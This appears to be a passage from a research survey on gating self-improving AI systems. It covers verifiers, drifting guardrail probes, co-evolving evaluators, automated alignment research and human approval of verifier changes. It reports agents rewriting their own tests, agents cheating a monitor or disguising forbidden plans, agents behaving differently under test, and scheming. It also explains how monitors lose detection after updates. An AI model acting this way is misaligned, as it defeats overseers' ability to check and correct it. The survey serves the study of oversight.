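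*Third Eye*, an experimental study, recommends measuring performance after both the current update and the next one, and comparing both results with those of leaving the model unchanged. In one comparison of 32 runs, a selective policy that accepted about 22% of the candidates chosen for it finished 0.27 percentage points below a policy of never updating. The difference could be due to chance, but the selective policy showed no benefit. Doing better than a loop that accepts every update is therefore a low standard for a gate.

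### Updates that look the same to the verifier

More test data cannot help if the verifier does not record what matters. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin et al., 2026) illustrates this with a small simulated world in which an agent must reach a goal without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four possible programs each earn a task reward of 50 in five steps, but two of them disturb the sushi. A verifier that reads only the reward and step count receives the same input for all four, so it has to treat them alike, whatever the threshold.

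DoppelVet adds a comparison before an update becomes permanent:

1. It searches for alternative updates that give the existing verifier exactly the same readings as the proposed one.
2. It picks the alternative whose visible behaviour differs most from the proposal's.
3. It runs both from the same saved state and shows the two records to a language model, which rates how risky the proposal is compared with the alternative.
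4. It repeats the question with the records in the opposite order and averages the ratings, because language models can favour whichever comes first.
5. It accepts, rejects or abstains. An abstention leaves the agent unchanged, and DoppelVet always abstains if it finds no alternative that behaves differently.

Duan and colleagues evaluated the ratings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful update gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over nine language models, the comparison raised AUC from 0.762 to 0.940 in the simulated worlds and from 0.681 to 0.826 for customer service agents. The improvement varied by model. In the simulated worlds, GPT-4.1 went from 0.493 to 0.925, while Claude Opus 5 was already at 0.994 without the comparison.

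One version of DoppelVet, with its thresholds fixed in advance, accepted 226 of 260 safe updates (87%) and 10 of 186 harmful ones (5.4%). These rates are close to those of the imaginary gate at the start of this section. If 20% of proposed updates were harmful, there would be about a 46% chance that 50 updates accepted by DoppelVet included no harmful ones.

Duan and colleagues also ran ten rounds of self-updating from each of 464 starting programs. The original verifier let at least one harmful update through in 47% of the runs, compared with 0.9% for DoppelVet, which also kept 90% of the safe updates. The runs took place in small worlds where a computer could list every possible program and a hidden score measured the damage exactly.

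The results for customer service agents were much weaker. Conversations with a policy violation fell from 40 to 34 out of 176. In 28 of the automatically generated pairs of written memories, the two memories earned the same rewards but differed in safety. DoppelVet picked the safer one in 17 of these pairs, not far above chance. A comparison also cannot show that the better update is acceptable, as Duan and colleagues acknowledge. If both updates are harmful, the less harmful one may pass.

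### Monitors built for an earlier version

Even an unchanged verifier can stop working properly when the system it monitors changes. A probe is a small classifier that scores a model's internal activity and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes that stay fixed while the model they monitor is updated.

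In an anonymous study from October 2026, researchers trained probes on one version of the language model OLMo-3-7B or Apertus-8B and applied them unchanged to other versions. They set each probe's threshold to give false alarms on 5% of harmless inputs to the original version. On the other versions, the probes still ranked inputs in much the same order, but the thresholds no longer gave a 5% false-alarm rate. Updates to a model that had already been through post-training changed this rate less than updates to a base model.

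Suppose harmless inputs score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms and catches 91% of harmful inputs. If an update lowers every score by 0.5, the order of the inputs stays the same and so does the AUC. But the old threshold now catches only 80% of harmful inputs. False alarms also fall to 1.6%, so an operator might think the monitor had improved.

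Designers can reset the threshold after each update using the new model's scores on harmless inputs. This restores the false-alarm rate, with a formal guarantee if the inputs are suitably sampled at random, but it does not restore the detection rate. If an update lowered the average harmful score from 3 to 1 and did not change the harmless scores, the threshold would stay the same and the probe would catch only 26% of harmful inputs. Checking for such a drop requires new harmful examples, which are harder to collect than harmless ones.

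### Rare failures and untested conditions

All these methods support conclusions only about what the designers measured, in conditions like those they sampled. Wu and colleagues note that their certificate cannot correct a badly chosen objective and places no limit on catastrophic losses. For example, a new version could solve two more tasks per hundred but also delete a customer's records once in 10,000 tasks. Its average score would rise, and a test of 1,000 tasks would have a 90% chance of missing the deletions.

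Designers can test for rare failures directly, but the rarer the failure, the more tests they need. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, designers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks takes about three million tests without a failure, and designers must repeat them for each new version.

A larger sample does not help if the candidate behaves differently under test, as the digital organisms did when they stopped reproducing in the test environment. More tests would only measure its behaviour under test more precisely. A larger sample also does not help if conditions change after deployment. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) studies agents that write programs to act for them, with built-in checks that call the agent back if something goes wrong. The loop keeps a new program only if it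 does the task better, so nothing in the loop measures whether those checks still work. A gate could test these checks by introducing faults on purpose, but the result would cover only the kinds of fault somebody had thought to introduce.

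## When the goal cannot be formally checked

Most of the gates described above apply a standard fixed in advance. But nobody can write an exact standard for a good research paper or an honest model, so designers use a substitute, such as human grades or a language model acting as a judge. Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that the quality of this substitute limits what any self-improvement loop can achieve.

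If designers freeze the evaluator that replaces a formal check, the loop may exploit its blind spots or outgrow it. If every candidate scores 98% on an exam, the exam no longer shows which one is better. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a system invents a concept whose value lies in problems that nobody could state beforehand. Entropy is an example from physics, since a test written before the concept existed could not have measured its full value. But if the evaluator changes along with the system, a higher score may mean only that the standard has dropped.

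### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a system whose evaluator can change, but only at set times and only if the new version does better on examples with known answers. The system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each workspace holds agents that do a task such as writing papers, evaluators that judge that kind of work, and a meta-agent that edits their code and its own. Only the code that runs the search and records the scores stays fixed.

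The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. Freeze one evaluator, which then scores every task agent for the whole epoch.
2. Meanwhile, breed new evaluators and score them on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers.
3. At the end of the epoch, replace the frozen evaluator if a challenger has a higher anchor score. A tie keeps the old one.
4. After a replacement, erase every score that depended on the old evaluator, and score agents again when the search returns to them.

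Accept-or-reject decisions on real papers serve as the anchor for paper reviewers, and marks people gave to Olympiad solutions serve as the anchor for proof graders.

To be cautious, the anchor score uses a low percentile, such as the 5th, of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples scores about 0.64, while one that is right on 85 of 100 scores about 0.78, so an evaluator rarely wins by being lucky on a few examples.

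If every measured score is within η of the evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, the winner is at most 2η less accurate than the best candidate. With η at one percentage point, a replacement could lower accuracy by up to two points. These losses cannot add up over many replacements as long as the earlier evaluators stay among the candidates, because each winner is within two points of the best candidate.

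Erasing the old scores was essential. In a run that kept them, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of the agents. Rescoring agents takes a lot of work, so each epoch is longer than the last. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before, the total work stays within about twice the budget.

In dual-loop terms, the anchor, the replacement rule and the scoring code form the trusted core, and the evaluator is outside it.

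### Results in papers and proofs

Iacob and colleagues compared their paper writer with one from a similar search whose evaluator never changed. Four AI reviewers then judged papers by both:

| AI reviewer | Accepted from the fixed-evaluator writer | Accepted from the best Red Queen writer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sakana AI's reviewer | 1% | 5% |
| Reviewer from the earlier HyperAgents system | 12% | 40% |
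| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 86% |
| Red Queen reviewer | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The best Red Queen writer took about five times as much search, but another from the same run averaged 38.8% with nearly equal search. When the Red Queen reviewer is excluded, the average still rises from 25.7% to 43.7%, so the improvement carried over to reviewers that had not guided the search. However, no person reviewed the papers, and the four AI reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the same writer's work. The experiment shows that the writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but not whether the papers were better science.

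The reviewers also had a bias that the anchor could not reveal. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Yet it was more accurate on the anchor than the reviewer that later corrected the bias, so selecting on the anchor alone would have favoured the biased reviewer.

To correct the bias, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of the AI-written papers and 32% of the human ones, and agreed with 80% of the original decisions on the human papers. Half of the human papers had originally been accepted, so nearly all the reviewer's mistakes must have been rejections of those papers. Similar acceptance rates are fair only if the AI-written papers were as good as the human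 ones, and nobody checked whether they were.

The results in mathematics were less clear. The co-evolved grader matched human marks better than the fixed baselines did, and its search used a third of the resources. The best prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator prover and 4.07 for a hand-designed prover. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so the differences could be due to chance. Without the Red Queen grader on the panel, the best prover scored 4.03 and the hand-designed one 4.08.

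None of these experiments measured alignment. In a blog post about the system, Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor stops the evaluator from drifting but also limits it to what the known answers can measure. They suggest adding richer objectives and keeping the anchor only as a guardrail. The rule against AI-written papers was a first example of such an objective, and it had no known answers to anchor it.

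### Verifiers written by AI

Veritas creates a new verifier for each task before anyone has attempted it, so the verifier cannot adapt to a particular candidate. A coding agent writes the verifier from the task and its starting environment, without seeing a solution. The agent also gets a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, nine rules for writing verifiers and, for some tasks, a searchable library of 19,603 domain rules.

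Zhang and colleagues measured how well these verifiers agreed with the benchmarks' official ones, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If half of the candidates are correct and the verifier passes half, agreement on 90% of them gives a kappa of 0.8. Veritas reached 0.79 on customer service tasks, 0.72 on software bugs, and 0.47 and 0.55 on two benchmarks of work at a computer terminal. These were the best results among eight systems using the same model. But under the same assumption, a kappa of 0.47 means agreement on only about 73% of candidates, which is too low for the verifier to serve as a reliable gate.

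Most of the errors were rejections of correct work, which are safer than acceptances of wrong work. But the test made wrong work easier to reject, because many of the wrong candidates were reference solutions with a damaged line, step or file, and none came from a search optimized to pass the verifier.

Veritas also went through a self-improvement loop. In each of 32 rounds, a model or the researchers proposed a change to how Veritas writes verifiers. The loop kept a change only if it raised agreement with the official verdicts on separate tasks, and four changes passed. The loop relies on the official verdicts, which Zhang and colleagues first had to screen because some official verifiers were faulty. Both systems reduce the human judgement needed for each new task, but they still need a reference that people have checked.

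### How a changing evaluator loses validity

One system's acceptance scores rose while its correctness fell. Pu and colleagues cite other 2026 studies in which a measure stopped measuring what it was meant to. In one, a model that wrote tasks and a model that solved them increasingly agreed on wrong answers. Another found that graders can become more permissive without any gain in ability. In a third, agents rewrote their own tests and could keep scoring high on them while their performance on sealed tests fell. An outside acceptance check reduced the damage.

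An evaluator can also become unstable without becoming lenient. *DARC* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which two models took turns training, one to write difficult questions and the other to answer them. The questions' difficulty for any given solver went up and down instead of rising steadily as intended. The question writer targets the limit of the solver's ability, which shifts with each round of training.

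Freezing the evaluator is also risky. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) found that further training improved an evaluator more when it used answers from the current model, while training on answers from the original model could make the evaluator worse. An evaluator therefore needs training on current answers, but that training must not make it more lenient toward them. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a co-evolving evaluator is useful when it reveals weaknesses that matter to the task, and harmful when it hides them by becoming more favourable.

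Designers can tell improvement in the system from changes in the evaluator by keeping old versions of the system and scoring them again. Suppose the score rises from 60 to 75 while the evaluator also changes. If the new evaluator gives the old version 72, 12 of the 15 points come from the evaluator. This comparison cannot detect a blind spot that both evaluators share, so Pu and colleagues also call for a reference that is independent of the loop. Gong and colleagues add that a fixed reference loses coverage as new kinds of failure appear. They recommend keeping the old references when adding new ones, and scoring some of the same versions on both.

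### The argument against automating alignment research

The hardest goal to check may be alignment itself. Some researchers hope that AI agents will do more and more of the research needed to align their successors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this plan could fail disastrously even if the agents never try to sabotage it. Their argument runs as follows:

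1. The research must produce an overall safety assessment, a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Producing it involves judgements that have no clear criteria and that people get systematically wrong. Researchers cannot let a dangerous model loose to see what it does, so they must decide how much indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, says about its real conduct. They must also combine many such results.
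3. The assessment will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or AI agents trained on human feedback produce it.
4. These errors will be harder to find in AI research than in human research.
5. Science usually corrects its mistakes by trying again, but an overly optimistic assessment could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.
6. Agents must therefore do this work reliably the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train them to.

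Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for the fourth premise. Training on human approval leaves the errors that people are least likely to catch. Agents make unfamiliar mistakes, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test see what the test is for. Copies of one model share weaknesses. Agents produce more research than people can read closely, and some of it may eventually rest on arguments people cannot follow.

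Combining evidence can go wrong even if every result is correct. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new agent is scheming, and it passes ten studies that test for this. A scheming agent passes each study half the time, and any other agent always passes. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.02%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent passes every time. The probability is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher, and more studies of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

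Researchers have two main proposals for training agents to make such judgements. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill transfers, but confirming that it does requires checking the original task. The other is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate. Some of the smaller judgements will still be difficult, and existing methods do not include a way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

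The second and fifth premises are strong for models capable of serious harm but weaker for today's models, whose misconduct researchers can often observe safely and correct. The fourth premise is plausible but untested, since it compares AI research with human research that has serious errors of its own.

### Ten failures that agents could measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner avoid much of this difficulty in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by choosing problems with public benchmarks. Their work, part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, covers ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. They judge a fix by its benchmark score rather than a reviewer's impression.

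For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate evaluator calculated for each benchmark:

```
gap closed  =  (new score - original score) / (1 - original score)
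```

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and appeared in almost all audits, in which another AI invented new situations to provoke the failure. Gains from optimising a single benchmark did not generalise, so the variety of tests mattered.

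For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts and so includes some luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both points. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

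The check on general ability was loose enough that it could miss a drop of about 11 points. The score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Such losses could add up over several updates.

Another weakness of the audits is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and graded them. A blind spot common to Claude models could affect both the fix and the audit, the kind of correlation Bowkis and colleagues warn about. The held-out benchmarks reduce this concern because some use fixed scoring rules.

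A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result.

In a separate test closer to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been optimising that score, so the result is weaker evidence than a held-out test would be.

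Chen, Wen and Kirchner limit their claim to well-characterised failures. Agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark, and some failures may appear only in work that lasts for days. The study also did not test whether the fixes survive extensive later training on other tasks. It therefore does not refute Bowkis and colleagues, whose paper it cites as a reason for choosing measurable problems. Somebody still has to judge how likely it is that a model is not scheming, because good scores on ten benchmarks do not give that probability.

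### Authority over changes to the verifier

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms. If people build a system to do all later alignment research and take no further part, building that system is the last alignment work they do, and whether it is aligned is settled at that point. Conitzer does favour some help from AI, and thinks an automated alignment process would be better than none if recursive self-improvement went ahead anyway.

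One reply is that people can automate most of the research and keep authority over the verifier. Agents could propose new tests and gather evidence, but a person would have to approve any change to the acceptance standard. Pu and colleagues recommend something close to this. They say a candidate may propose a new safeguard but should not be the only one to approve it, and the power to approve changes and restore earlier versions should lie outside what the candidate can modify. People would then continue to make decisions after building the research system, because each change to the standard would need their approval.

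This answers the objection only if the approval reflects people's own judgment. Conitzer worries that people will stop understanding the process and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding bail who sees that a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. If judges defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people may find it much harder to contradict a superhuman one.

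A person who needs a working day to understand a change to a verifier before approving it can review about 250 changes a year, while a loop that proposes one every hour produces 8,760. Designers can reduce the number by allowing changes only at checkpoints, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does. If the checkpoints fall at evaluations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a run of 1,000 evaluations has only ten. The Red Queen Gödel Machine makes these changes automatically, but a designer could require a person to approve each one. The old verifier would have to stay in place until the reviewer had finished, even if that delayed the loop.

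Software developers already report this kind of pressure. In comments collected by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), one developer says code is being generated 10 to 25 times faster but review capacity has not increased to match, and another finds reading AI-written code more draining than writing code.

Reviewers may also change with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code from AI agents approved 14.5 percentage points more of it in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The proposed changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found a smaller rise in approval, from 30.5% to 36.6%, between the first and second halves of 400 reviewers' work, and no decline in four simple measures of their written comments. Approval rates cannot show whether the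 reviewers became careless or learned when to trust the agents.

Planting changes known to be bad would help test the reviewers. If they caught 19 of 20 at first but only 12 of 20 a year later, their authority would have weakened even though they still signed every approval. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for alignment research, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

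Reviewers need to know how a new verifier's decisions would differ from the old one's, even if they don't follow every line of it. Pu and colleagues suggest running both versions on the same saved candidates. If 30 verdicts out of 1,000 change, people can study those 30 cases and decide which version was right. This works only while people can judge the cases, and it doesn't show how the versions would differ on future candidates.

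Conitzer also considers a future in which AI reasons with concepts that people cannot grasp. Asking people to approve its decisions would then be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. People could still refuse every change and keep a verifier they understood, but a fixed verifier would limit improvement, and the system might learn to exploit it.
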